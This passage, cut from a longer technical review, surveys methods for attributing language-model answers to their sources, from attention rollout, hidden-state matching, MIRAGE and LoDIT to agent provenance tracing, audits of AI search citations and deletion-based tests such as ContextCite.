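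$$A_l=\tfrac12 W_l+\tfrac12 I,\qquad \tilde A_1=A_1,\qquad \tilde A_l=A_l\,\tilde A_{l-1}.$$

The product multiplies the weights along each path from an input token to a position in layer $l$, then adds the results. Suppose a model has two layers and reads three tokens, one each from a passage, a question and an answer. In the first layer, the question token attends to the passage token with weight 0.8 and to itself with weight 0.2, while the answer token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the answer token attends only to the question token, so it never attends to the passage directly. After halving, the weight from question to passage is 0.4 and the weight from answer to question is 0.5, so rollout gives the passage a score of $0.5\times0.4=0.2$.

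Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest possible flow between an input token and a later position. They estimate that doubling the length of the text makes rollout take four times as long and attention flow sixteen times as long.

They tested rollout and flow on a small six-layer model that predicted whether a sentence's missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured how much the probability of the correct choice changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation between these changes and the attention scores was 0.29 for raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The improvement did not carry over to a larger pretrained model that classified film reviews. There they compared the scores with gradients instead, and all three correlations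 were below 0.15.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, published later in 2020, criticized Abnar and Zuidema's evaluation for comparing their methods only with raw attention and for using no benchmark that established the important words independently of the network. Their models were encoders, in which every token can attend to the whole text. In a decoder-only model, every later token can attend to the first tokens but few can attend to the last, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout will favour early tokens unless the user corrects for this.

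O'Neill and colleagues tried a version of rollout on language models and found it less useful than a simple average over selected layers. Rollout's scores converged on a few chunks of the input and varied little. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that the early layers' attention to words such as "the" caused this, though the bias towards early tokens may have contributed. Rollout also ignores value vectors and the feed-forward parts of the layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, and does not equate this with how the hidden states change.

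### The dispute over attention as explanation

Two papers from 2019 are still central to the debate about whether attention weights explain a model's output. They study older networks, mainly the BiLSTM, which processes a text word by word in both directions, here with a single attention layer on top. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

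For the first condition, they compared the attention weights with gradients and with the change in output after removing each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, it was about 0.37 for gradients and 0.30 for removal. On questions about CNN news articles, it was 0.20 and 0.16. In a simpler network that did not mix information between words before the attention layer, the correlation with gradients was much higher, about 0.65 on the reviews and 0.48 on the news questions.

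That difference suggests a reason for the weak correlations. In a BiLSTM, the vector for a word already contains information about its neighbours, so attention to the vector is not the same as attention to the word. Transformers have the same problem because they mix information between tokens in every layer.

To test the second condition, Jain and Wallace replaced a trained model's attention weights and left everything else fixed. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste". A very different set of weights emphasized "was" and produced practically the same prediction. They concluded that highlighting either word as the reason for the prediction would be misleading.

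Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the second test. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any one model would produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one.

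One test in "Attention is not not Explanation" replaced the learned attention weights with equal weights, and the score for sorting news articles by topic barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960. Such a task is a poor test of attention because the model doesn't need it. Another test trained whole models to keep the original predictions while using different attention weights. This worked, but the weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found.

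Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On detecting diabetes from hospital records, this network scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the alternative ones and 0.404 with equal weights, so the original weights carried useful information about which words mattered. On a similar task about anemia, the alternative weights did just as well.

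These were all classification tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) also tried to train alternative models for question answering and entailment, but the method did not yield different attention weights. Those tasks may leave less room for attention to vary, or the training method may have failed.

For source attribution, the first condition matters more than the second. A method's scores need to agree with what happens when someone removes a passage, but the method can name a passage that changed the answer without giving the only possible explanation. Both sides accepted that attention weights in BiLSTMs agreed poorly with the effects of removal. The dispute is a reason to check attention scores against deletion, but neither of the 2019 papers tested a transformer, so it doesn't settle how well selected heads in a modern model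 would do.

### Matching hidden states

Models that answer from documents often copy phrases and join them with their own words. *Peering into the Mind of Language Models* (Phukan, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the hidden states might record where each copied phrase came from.

Their method puts the document, the question and the finished answer into one text, runs a language model over it once, and takes the hidden states $h^l$ from a single layer $l$. It first looks for copied tokens. Answer token $i$ counts as copied if its hidden state is close enough to that of at least one document token $j$:

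$$\max_{j}\;\cos\!\big(h^{l}_{i},\,h^{l}_{j}\big)>\theta.$$

The second stage finds the source of a copied phrase. The program averages the hidden states of the phrase's tokens and finds the document tokens closest to this average. Around each of these tokens, it tries windows of different lengths, averages the hidden states in each window, and selects the window whose average has the highest cosine similarity to the phrase's average. If the document consists of separate passages, each passage gets the score of its best window.

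On QuoteSum, a set of questions with about three passages each, the method identified the correct passage for 89.95% of copied phrases when it used the hidden states of Mistral-7B. GPT-4, prompted to do the same task, reached 90.59%, and the word-counting formula BM25 reached 75.72%. On the second test set, which had an average of 69 passages per answer, the method reached 77.71%, compared with 68.20% for BM25, 62.11% for GPT-4 and 92.04% for people. The results for detecting copied tokens are less informative, because the best-scoring threshold on the second set marked practically every token as copied.

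This method is similarity matching with a language model in place of the embedding model. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) criticize it in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* for not capturing the context's influence on the answer. The test data support this criticism, because none of the models whose hidden states Phukan and colleagues compared had written the answers. People wrote the QuoteSum answers, and commercial search engines wrote the others. The method's accuracy therefore cannot depend on a record of copying made when the answer was written.

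The results by layer also suggest that much of the accuracy comes from matching words. The larger models did best at layer 0, where a token's vector does not yet depend on its context. Phukan and colleagues excluded that layer when they chose the best one. When they had GPT-4 paraphrase the answers, accuracy with Mistral-7B fell by about three percentage points. But BM25 lost less than two points because the paraphrases kept the names intact, so this was not a hard test of matching by meaning.

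Hidden states help when the same phrase occurs in several passages. In these cases, the early layers did worse than a random choice among the occurrences, and the middle or later layers did best. In those later layers, a token's hidden state reflects the text before it, so a program can tell two mentions of the same name apart without cutting the document into chunks.

### Gradients and MIRAGE

A gradient comes closer to measuring a causal effect than cosine similarity does, but it describes the effect of a very small change, whereas removing a passage is a large one. Suppose only two next words are possible and the model gives one of them probability $p$. The slope of $p$ with respect to the difference between the two words' scores is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p=0.5$ but about 0.01 when $p=0.99$. A passage that made the model almost certain can therefore have a small gradient, a problem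 usually called saturation.

Integrated gradients, which Bau Lab recommends for this problem, add up the slopes along a path from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, the difference between the two outputs. They depend on the baseline, which might be a row of zeros or of padding tokens. Points along the path may not correspond to any real text. Bau Lab estimates that the method takes about 50 to 300 passes through the model.

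The method that Qi and colleagues developed, called MIRAGE, uses ordinary gradients but begins with a deletion test. It runs the model over the answer with the retrieved documents and again without them. For each answer token $i$, it compares the two probability distributions over possible next tokens $w$:

$$m_i=\sum_w P^{\,i}_{\text{ctx}}(w)\,\log\frac{P^{\,i}_{\text{ctx}}(w)}{P^{\,i}_{\text{no-ctx}}(w)}.$$

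This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the documents make no difference. When only two words are possible, it is about 0.009 if the documents raise the probability of "Berlin" from 0.97 to 0.99, and about 4.2 if they raise a word's probability from 0.01 to 0.95. MIRAGE selects tokens that score at least one standard deviation above the average for the answer. An alternative version sets the threshold using human-labelled examples.

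For each selected token $y_i$, the program then finds the token $y'_i$ that the model would have produced at that point without the documents. It puts the documents back and gives every document token $c_j$ the score

$$a_{ij}=\Big\lVert\nabla_{c_j}\big(p(y_i)-p(y'_i)\big)\Big\rVert_2.$$

If the model wrote "Hamburg" where it would otherwise have written "Berlin", the score measures how sensitive its preference for "Hamburg" is to each document token. The program keeps the three highest-scoring document tokens, or the top 5%, and cites the documents that contain them. Each sentence gets all the citations of its selected tokens.

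The deletion step tests whether the documents as a group changed the prediction, so this part of MIRAGE measures causal contribution. But MIRAGE divides credit among the documents using gradients alone. The length of a gradient is never negative, so a document that makes "Hamburg" less likely can score as high as one that makes it more likely. The standard threshold is relative to the rest of the answer, so an answer that hardly depended on the documents will usually still have a few tokens above it.

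Qi and colleagues first compared MIRAGE with human judgements of whether each document supported the answer to a short factual question in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian or Telugu. MIRAGE agreed with the annotators in 83.4% of cases with the standard threshold and 86.7% with the one set from labelled examples, using the top 5% of document tokens. An entailment classifier with 11 billion parameters agreed in 68.0% of cases, or 84.2% after machine translation into English.

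The second test used long answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and the entailment classifier was again used to score the citations. For Zephyr 7B, MIRAGE's citations scored 45.6 on F1, which combines precision and recall, against 30.6 for citations the model wrote itself. For Llama 2 7B, F1 rose only from 26.0 to 27.6, and precision fell from 37.9 to 26.2. These are old, small models that often failed to cite anything, and Llama 2 left 62% of its sentences without a citation.

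Both tests measure support, so they can't show whether MIRAGE identified the documents that caused the answer. Qi and colleagues offer individual examples as evidence of faithfulness. In one, the answer states that entering a code prevents false alarms, but the document describes using a code to stop a siren that has already gone off. The entailment classifier classified the document as support, while MIRAGE cited nothing. MIRAGE's result was correct in the sense that the document doesn't support the claim. But a model could have produced the claim by misinterpreting the document, and Qi and colleagues did not test for this by deleting only that document.

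### Logits of document identifiers

In *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens*, Albarede, Moreno and colleagues (2025) tested MIRAGE with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, against their own method, LoDIT. LoDIT marks each document with an identifier such as "AA" or "BB". At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, which it converts into a probability. LoDIT reads the identifiers' logits while the model writes ordinary words. It cites a document for a sentence if the document's identifier scores above a threshold for more than 75% of the sentence's tokens.

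Before fine-tuning, a model's identifier logits are a poor guide, partly because models give some tokens higher logits regardless of the documents. Albarede and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on 20,312 examples with labelled citations. The training pushed the logit towards 4 for documents cited in the label, towards 2 for other documents in the context, and towards lower values for documents outside it. Without this training, a combined score for answers, refusals and citations fell by 22% to 47%, depending on the dataset.

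The citation scores, out of 100, were as follows.

| Method | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MIRAGE** | 52.92 | 23.70 | 39.47 |
| **Model prompted to write citations** | 60.85 | 21.50 | 43.77 |
| **Model fine-tuned to write citations** | 84.52 | 51.05 | 39.91 |
| **LoDIT** | 82.69 | 41.91 | 53.28 |

On two of the three datasets, MIRAGE did worse than simply asking the model for citations. This result weakens the case for using MIRAGE to find supporting documents, but it is less informative about how well MIRAGE finds causes, because the score rewards citations that support the answer and would count a document that misled the model as a wrong citation. (The paper's text gives MIRAGE's score on QAMPARI as 30.68, but only 23.70 fits the averages in the paper's results.)

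Albarede and colleagues write that the identifier logits capture the causal influence of each document, but there is little reason to think so from their training method, which teaches the model to reproduce labels for support. In their own example, the identifier of the right document was not among the thousand highest-scoring tokens, so its logit would have had almost no effect on which word the model wrote. The logits might still track causal influence, but a deletion test would be needed to show this.

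LoDIT is fast because it produces its scores along with the answer. On ASQA it took 403 milliseconds per query, while a variant that compared the identifier scores with and without the documents took 771. But LoDIT requires fine-tuning the model that writes the answers, and it did best with five documents in the context, the number used in training.

### Recording the states or computing them again

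LoDIT collects its scores while the model writes the answer, but a program can also save the text and run the same model over it later. Later tokens can't change earlier hidden states, so one pass over the saved text reproduces the original attention weights and hidden states, apart from small rounding differences. This requires the same model weights and exactly the same tokens, including any hidden instructions and every document in its original position. If the operator has updated the model or failed to save a retrieved document, the second pass won't reproduce the original computation.

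Qi and colleagues applied this condition in their multilingual test. They had the original model answer each question again from the full set of documents, and kept only the cases where it reproduced the answer that annotators had judged. This reduced the test set from 4,720 examples to 1,144. They warn that forcing another model to process the same answer would probably make the attribution less valid, because that model would not naturally have written it.

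Recording everything takes a lot of memory. A model with 80 layers of 64 heads might write 500 tokens after a context of 8,000 tokens. Storing only the attention weights from answer tokens to context tokens, at two bytes each, would take $80\times64\times500\times8{,}000\times2$ bytes, or about 41 gigabytes. O'Neill and colleagues give a range of 10 to 50 gigabytes per request for a model with 70 billion parameters. Averaging over heads as the model runs would cut the 41 gigabytes to about 0.6, but the user could no longer choose between heads afterwards.

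Hidden states take much less space. With vectors of 8,192 numbers, one layer of the same text needs about 0.14 gigabytes. Gradients add computing time, because MIRAGE needs two forward passes and then a backward pass for every answer token it selects. Its computing time therefore rises with the length of the answer as well as the size of the model.

All these methods need a model whose weights the user can run, or an operator willing to return internal values.

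### Proxy models and Baseten's system

A proxy model avoids both the memory problem and the access problem. The program gives the documents and the finished answer to another model and reads that model's activations. But these activations can only show how the proxy processes the answer. If the original model answered from what it learned in training, the proxy may still put most of its attention on a passage with the same fact, because that passage helps it predict the words of the answer.

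Baseten's attention system, which found the source line that cosine similarity missed in the clinical-note example, usually uses a proxy for the model that writes the answer. O'Neill and colleagues explain that storing attention while the model writes would force Baseten to serve fewer requests at once, and that attribution must add less than a tenth of a second. They therefore run a dedicated attribution model on separate, smaller graphics processors. It typically extracts attention from 10 to 15 layers, rather than all 80 in a large model, which cuts memory use by a factor of five to eight.

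To decide which layers to read, a team of doctors compared the attention from different layers without knowing which layer each came from. In both Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2.5-32B, they preferred layers from about halfway through the model to just before the end. O'Neill and colleagues adopted the average attention over layers 38 to 56 of Qwen2.5-32B as their "ground truth", but conceded that the choice was not entirely principled. They do not report how many doctors took part or how strongly the doctors agreed.

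The company then looked for substitutes that needed less computation. It compared how different models and layers distributed attention from chunks of the output to chunks of the input. The 14-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 came quite close to the reference. In the larger model, most single layers between 38 and 56 also agreed well with the average, so the team suggests that one to three layers might be enough. It reports a correlation above 0.9 between the attention patterns of its reduced set of layers and those of the full model.

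That correlation shows that a smaller computation can reproduce the reference, but not that the reference identifies the cause of an answer. The doctors chose the layers whose attention fell where they expected the information to be. Someone who knows medicine will expect the source of "forehead contusion" to be the line about the forehead, whether or not the model used it. The procedure therefore selects for attention that resembles human judgements of support. This may be what a doctor checking a note wants, but it gives no independent evidence about what caused the model's answer.

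O'Neill and colleagues object to cosine similarity because it does not come from the model that wrote the text. The same objection applies to their proxy, which they also offer for the outputs of closed commercial models. They suggest that a substitute may be close enough because Qwen models of different sizes had similar attention patterns, and because they expect fine-tuning to change attention little, though they were still investigating the effect of fine-tuning. Neither reason would show that Qwen's attention matches that of an unrelated closed model, or that either model's attention to a passage matches the effect of removing that passage on the answer. For customers who need attribution for regulators, Baseten runs the model that wrote the answer and uses essentially all of its layers.

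## Tests against marked sources, and systems in use

Researchers most often test attribution methods on answers whose sources are already marked. Either annotators mark the passage that supports each part of an answer, or dataset builders have answers written from chosen passages and record those passages. The method then selects passages, and a program compares them with the marked ones. Precision is the share of selected passages that are marked, and recall is the share of marked passages that the method selected.

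*DeepTRACE* (2025), a framework for auditing AI research tools, gives an example. An answer contains seven citations, and four of them point to a source that supports the statement. A perfect system could have made ten correct links between statements and sources. Precision is therefore 4/7, or 0.57, and recall is 4/10. The usual combined score is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

which comes to 8/17 here, or about 0.47.

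Annotators mark the passages that support an answer, and their marks stay the same whichever model is tested. A method therefore gets full credit for naming a marked passage even if the model answered from memory, and it may get none for finding a passage that the model misread. A high score shows only that the method finds the evidence a person would choose.

### Attention, hidden states and gradients on the same answers

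*Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of activation tracing on QuoteSum and VERI-GRAN, the two datasets that Phukan and colleagues used for their hidden-state method. For each marked phrase in an answer, a method must identify the right passage in QuoteSum or the right sentence in VERI-GRAN. One of the three is the gradient method that MIRAGE uses in its second step.

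Their own method uses the attention weights of one layer near the middle of the model, averaged over its heads. For each answer token, it keeps the two document tokens with the highest weights. It then discards isolated tokens, which removes many attention sinks, and adds up the remaining scores in each passage.

A decoder-only model processes each word without using the words after it. In the answer "The company earned one million dollars and two million dollars in 2012 and 2013, respectively", the model has not yet reached "in 2012" when it processes "one". Ding and colleagues therefore parse the sentence's grammar. For "one", their program finds the verb "earned" and the other words that belong to the same fact, leaves out "two million dollars" and "2013", and adds the attention scores of the related words to those of "one".

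These are the percentages of phrases for which each method named the right source. All rows except the first use Qwen2 7B.

| Method | QuoteSum | VERI-GRAN |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4, prompted** | 90.6 | 62.1 |
| **Gradients** | 71.3 | 64.5 |
| **Hidden states** | 80.4 | 67.1 |
| **Attention** | 79.4 | 70.9 |
| **Hidden states with grammar parse** | 89.4 | 81.9 |
| **Attention with grammar parse** | 93.3 | 84.6 |

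The parse makes more difference than the choice between attention and hidden states. But much of the gain on QuoteSum does not require one, because attention reached 92.5% using the whole sentence around the phrase. So the main problem was that a short phrase does not identify the claim it belongs to, which is also a problem for a similarity matcher.

Text matching does fairly well on these datasets. The BM25 scores that Phukan and colleagues reported are higher than Ding and colleagues' gradient results on both datasets and slightly higher than their plain hidden-state result on VERI-GRAN. Ding and colleagues did not include BM25 in this comparison, so it is unclear how well BM25 would do if it also received the rest of the sentence.

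Their lead over the hidden-state method also depends on which results for that method are used. With Llama 2 7B, they measured 77.1% for it on QuoteSum and 64.5% on VERI-GRAN, but Phukan and colleagues had reported 87.5% and 77.3%. Attention with the parse beats those earlier figures by 6.5 points on QuoteSum and by only 0.9 on VERI-GRAN.

Ding and colleagues then checked whether the named passages had affected the answer. They had Qwen2 write its own answers on QuoteSum, deleted the passage that each method named, and measured how far the log probability of the phrase fell. The average drop was 5.85 for hidden states and 4.08 for plain attention, although the two had scored almost equally on the human marks. Attention with the parse produced a drop of 6.17, close to the 6.41 from an exhaustive search for the most influential passage. The two tests used different answers and phrases, so their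 results are not directly comparable, but methods that score equally on the human marks can still differ on deletion.

The good results in the deletion test are hard to credit to a trace of Qwen2's computation. When Ding and colleagues used Llama 2's hidden states instead to find the passages behind Qwen2's answers, deleting those passages caused a drop of 5.97, slightly more than with Qwen2's own states. QuoteSum answers mostly copy from one of about three passages, so the passage that supports a phrase is usually also the one that caused it, and a method can find the cause by finding the support.

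Hidden states did much worse when the task was to cite sources for whole sentences in long answers. On ASQA, using an entailment classifier to score the citations, Ding and colleagues measured an F1 of 29.8 for hidden states, 42.9 for gradients and 56.1 for attention. The citations that Qwen2 wrote itself scored 55.3, so attention was barely better than asking the model for citations. On QuoteSum, plain attention took only 23 milliseconds per phrase, while gradients took almost three seconds.

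### Finding the exact words

Readers often want to check one claim in a sentence that contains several. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task in which a user highlights part of an answer and the system returns the words in the sources that support it. A model first rewrites the highlighted text as a claim that makes sense alone. In the paper's example, it replaces "They" with "consumers" in "They deserve to know what they are eating". The system then finds the evidence either by prompting a language model or by comparing hidden states, as Phukan and colleagues did.

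Models wrote the answers in this test, so there were no human-marked sources to compare with. Instead, an entailment classifier judged whether the returned words supported the highlighted claim. On summaries of several news articles, evidence from the prompted model passed 62.5% of the time and evidence from hidden states passed 18.0%. On long answers to questions, the figures were 65.1% and 19.0%. Even the complete sources passed only 82.2% of the time on the summaries and 69.5% on the long answers, so some failures come from unsupported claims or from the classifier.

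These hidden-state results are far below the 80% that Ding and colleagues measured on QuoteSum, but the task is harder because it requires finding the 25 or 30 words that contain a whole claim, rather than choosing one of three passages. Some of the gap may also come from Hirsch and colleagues' version of the method, which they had to rebuild because the code was not public. When an earlier step had narrowed the sources to short extracts, hidden states reached 46.6% on long answers, still well below the 83.0% for prompting.

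Prompting tended to leave out context. Hirsch and colleagues checked by hand, on 20 examples per condition, whether the returned words supported the rewritten, stand-alone claim. The words supported it in 39.0% of cases for summaries and 59.5% for long answers. In one case, the model found the issues that a claim listed but missed the words that tied them to the Supreme Court.

### Long documents with images

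Methods that use model internals did better in *MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026), which tested attribution in long PDF documents that mix text and images. A model wrote each question and answer from a selected passage, a selected image or a matching pair of the two. The marked source is therefore the material the model was given, which is closer to a record of origin than an annotator's judgement is. But the attribution method uses attention from Qwen3-VL-30B as it processes the finished answer together with the whole document. That is a different run on a different input from the one that produced the answer, so the attention cannot show how the answer was first produced.

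The method uses 90 labelled examples to choose its attention heads. For each example, it replaces the marked evidence with material from another document and measures how much each head's attention to that place falls. The paper calls this causal mediation analysis, but the score measures a change in attention, not a change in the answer. The method then averages the attention of the chosen heads over every image and over a sliding window of text, and cites whatever exceeds thresholds set using the same 90 examples.

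The table gives F1 scores on the remaining 608 questions. The prompted rows show the best of several set-ups for each kind of evidence.

| Method | Text | Image | Text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-VL, prompted** | 0.563 | 0.617 | 0.562 |
| **Qwen3-VL, attention with retrieval** | 0.665 | 0.786 | 0.601 |
| **GPT-5.4, prompted** | 0.888 | 0.763 | 0.663 |

Reading attention was better than prompting the same model in all three cases, and took 2.2 seconds per question instead of 15.7. According to the abstract, the method matches GPT-5.4, but this is true only for images. GPT-5.4 was far ahead on text.

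GPT-5.4's result on text depended heavily on similarity matching. Its F1 was 0.664 when it received the whole document, with captions in place of the images, and 0.888 when an embedding model first selected the five text chunks and five images most similar to the question and answer. The best system for text therefore compared embeddings to select candidates and had a strong model choose among them. Prompting it required no access to the model's internals.

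The scoring may also favour the attention method. A quotation shorter than the marked passage loses recall, even if it comes from the right place. Qwen3-VL with retrieval had a precision of 0.883 on text but a recall of only 0.380, as one would expect from a model that quotes the right passage too briefly. The attention method avoids most of this penalty because it sets its window to the typical length of the marked passages.

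### When a summary hides the source

In all the tests so far, the sources are documents and the answer comes straight after them. When a model works as an agent, it calls external programs (tools), reads the results, restates them and acts on them many messages later. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives an example from airline customer service. The agent uses a user ID from message 3 to find a booking record, which appears in message 9. In message 23 the customer gives a health reason, and in message 24 the agent works out from this and the booking record that travel insurance will provide a full refund. It tells the customer this in message 28.

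A single attention pass over the whole conversation gave the highest score to message 27, which confirms that the booking was cancelled and does not mention insurance. It missed messages 23 and 3 because message 24 already contained the conclusion, so the model had little need to attend to the evidence behind it when writing message 28. Tang and colleagues call this provenance collapse.

Deletion has the same problem. If someone removes the booking record but leaves the later conclusion, the model can still write the same sentence. When Tang and colleagues ran ContextCite in a single pass, it found only 38–41% of the original sources in ConFETTI, the shorter of their two sets of conversations.

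The solution is to repeat the attribution. The program finds up to three earlier messages that best explain the target phrase. If one came from the model, that message becomes the new target, and the program looks for its sources among the messages before it. If one is a tool result, a fixed rule links it to the model's request for that result, and the search continues from there. The search stops at messages from the user or the system operator, or after eight steps. At each step, the program keeps only links that score at least 85% as high as the strongest one.

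Tang and colleagues tested this on 3,970 phrases from 685 conversations, setting some aside to tune the method. With attention averaged over all layers and heads, a single pass found 11–38% of the original sources, depending on the model and the set of conversations. Tracing back message by message found 82–94%. For Llama 3.1 8B on ConFETTI, F1, which also penalizes naming wrong messages, rose from 44.3 to 81.4, so the gain there did not come just from naming more messages.

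Sources further back in a conversation are harder to find, so Tang and colleagues measured the effect of distance separately from that of the number of steps. Among ConFETTI sources within four messages of the answer, a single pass found 65.0% of those one step away but only 29.9% of those two or three steps away. When sources one step away were ten or more messages back, it found only 31.8%.

Embedding similarity was surprisingly good at finding the original sources in a single pass. On ConFETTI it found 58.5% of them, compared with 34.6% for Llama's average attention, presumably because an original record and a later restatement of it use similar words. But it was worse at identifying which message depended on which, with an F1 of 26.7 against 39.5 for attention. Tracing back raised these scores to 37.4 and 72.1, widening the gap.

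The annotations again limit what can be concluded about cause. Language models produced the reference graphs, and people reviewed a sample of 100 and settled the 1.1% of cases on which the models disagreed most. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with these graphs is not agreement with the model's internal causal graph. Many of the conversations came from GPT-4.1, but the attention data came from small open models.

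They also had each open model rewrite the agent's messages and then trace its own text. For Llama on ConFETTI, a single pass now found 70.1% of the original sources, and tracing back found 97.5%. This test was probably easier because it kept only phrases whose whole annotated path survived the rewriting. Still, single-pass attention may work better than the headline range suggests when it comes from the model that wrote the text.

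### Audits of AI search

Baseten has published how its system finds evidence for clinical notes, including that it chose which layers to use based on doctors' preferences. By contrast, outsiders who test an AI search engine can compare an answer with the pages it links to, but they usually cannot see how the system chose the links.

Google's AI Overviews, which appear above the ordinary search results, are answers that its Gemini model writes from retrieved web pages. Links to web pages can include a text fragment, which takes the browser to particular words on the page. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) used these fragments to help identify the passage that Google meant to cite. A fragment shows which passage Google links to, but not whether Gemini wrote the sentence in its answer from that passage or a program matched the two afterwards.

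The audit divided 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 claims. Of these, 84.6% appeared explicitly in the cited pages, and another 4.4% could be inferred from them. For the remaining 11%, the pages conflicted with one another, contradicted the claim or did not cover it.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found much weaker support when they sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. They used a classifier to check the 12,175 statements that could be compared with the pages cited for them. After correcting for the classifier's errors, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of these statements. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages said this.

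The topics explain some of the difference between the two audits, because the health questions were long and often complicated. The judges may also explain some of it. In a human check of the first audit, all the errors in judging support made the Overviews look better. In the second, people and the classifier disagreed on 19 of 100 statements, and in 16 of those the classifier had rejected a statement that people considered supported. The correction is meant to account for this, but it is based on that small sample.

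Another 20.8% of all statements in the health audit were factual claims without a citation. The audit found no citations in 17.6% of Overviews for high-risk questions, compared with 6.4% for low-risk ones. Some of the uncited claims may have come from Gemini's parametric knowledge, and others may have come from pages the system used but did not cite.

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the Overviews against criteria that physicians had written. Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate. Errors by the classifier and the grader could have hidden a weak relation. But support and accuracy can also differ because a model can state a correct fact from memory and cite an irrelevant page, or repeat a mistake from the page it cites.

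A page that supports an answer is weaker evidence if the page is unreliable. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a 2026 survey, reports an audit in which 71.4–86.3% of cited sources were credible, depending on the assistant and topic. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a detector of AI-written text flagged about 16% of the pages that four AI search engines had cited. Detectors make mistakes, so this figure is approximate. A page written by another language model may agree with an answer because both models learned the same error, in which case the agreement is little evidence that the answer is correct.

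### How readers treat citations

Unsupported citations do more harm when readers don't check them. Agnoli and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who saw an AI Overview rarely checked it against its sources and clicked fewer ordinary search results. They also cite work suggesting that citations make a language model's answer seem more credible. Together, these findings suggest that a citation can increase trust in a claim even when the cited page does not support it.

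Readers may leave claims unchecked partly because checking takes too much reading. Hirsch and colleagues estimated the amount from news summaries in which people had marked the supporting words. To check one fact, a reader must read about 128 characters if the system cites the exact words, 279 if it cites whole sentences, and 4,680 if it cites whole documents. Shorter evidence should make checking easier, but the study simulated users' highlights and did not test whether real readers would check more claims.

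## Tests that delete passages and measure the change

A deletion test can check whether the model needed a passage, which human marks cannot show. If a method has identified the passages that caused the answer, removing them should lower the answer's probability more than removing other passages would.

### Two deletion scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated ContextCite, their deletion method, with two scores. The top-$k$ log-probability drop comes from removing the $k$ passages that a method ranks highest, all at once. If $T_k$ is this set of passages, the score is

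$$D_k=\log p(R\mid C,Q)-\log p(R\mid C\setminus T_k,\,Q).$$

When $k$ is 1, this is $\Delta(s)$ for the top-ranked passage. To test one sentence of a longer answer, the program keeps the earlier sentences in place and measures only that sentence's probability.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all of a method's scores instead of only the highest. The program deletes passages at random many times. After each deletion it adds up the method's scores for the passages that remain, and treats the sum as a prediction of how probable the answer will be. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities:

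$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\Big(\Big\{\sum_i \tau_i\,v^{(j)}_i\Big\}_j,\;\Big\{p\big(R\mid C_{v^{(j)}},Q\big)\Big\}_j\Big).$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the method's score for passage $i$, $v^{(j)}_i$ is 1 if deletion $j$ keeps that passage and 0 otherwise, $C_{v^{(j)}}$ is the context left after that deletion, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. Suppose a method gives passages A, B and C scores of 3, 1 and 0, and the program tries four deletions.

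| Passages kept | Predicted effect | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| **A and B** | 4 | 0.90 |
| **A and C** | 3 | 0.70 |
| **B and C** | 1 | 0.15 |
| **C** | 0 | 0.20 |

The predictions put the two most probable cases in the right order but reverse the other two, so the LDS is 0.8.

### How ContextCite works

The simplest deletion method, leave-one-out, removes each passage on its own and uses the fall in log-probability as that passage's score. It needs one run of the model per passage. The Wikipedia articles in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' sample of the question set TyDi QA had 166 sentences on average, so scoring one answer would take about 166 runs. ContextCite removes many sentences at a time and works out their separate effects from as few as 32 runs:

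1. The program splits the context into sentences and keeps a random selection, with each sentence having an even chance of staying.
2. It runs the model on what remains and records the probability $p_j$ of the original answer.
3. It converts this probability into a logit, $y_j=\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$.
4. After $n$ such runs, it fits a linear formula that predicts the logit from which sentences were present.
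5. It uses the weight of each sentence in this formula as the sentence's score.

The logit helps because probabilities cannot go above 1. If the answer already has a probability of 0.95, another helpful sentence can add at most 0.05, but it can still raise the logit by any amount. The fit itself uses a technique called lasso, which finds the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(y_j-b-\sum_i w_i\,v^{(j)}_i\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i|w_i|.$$

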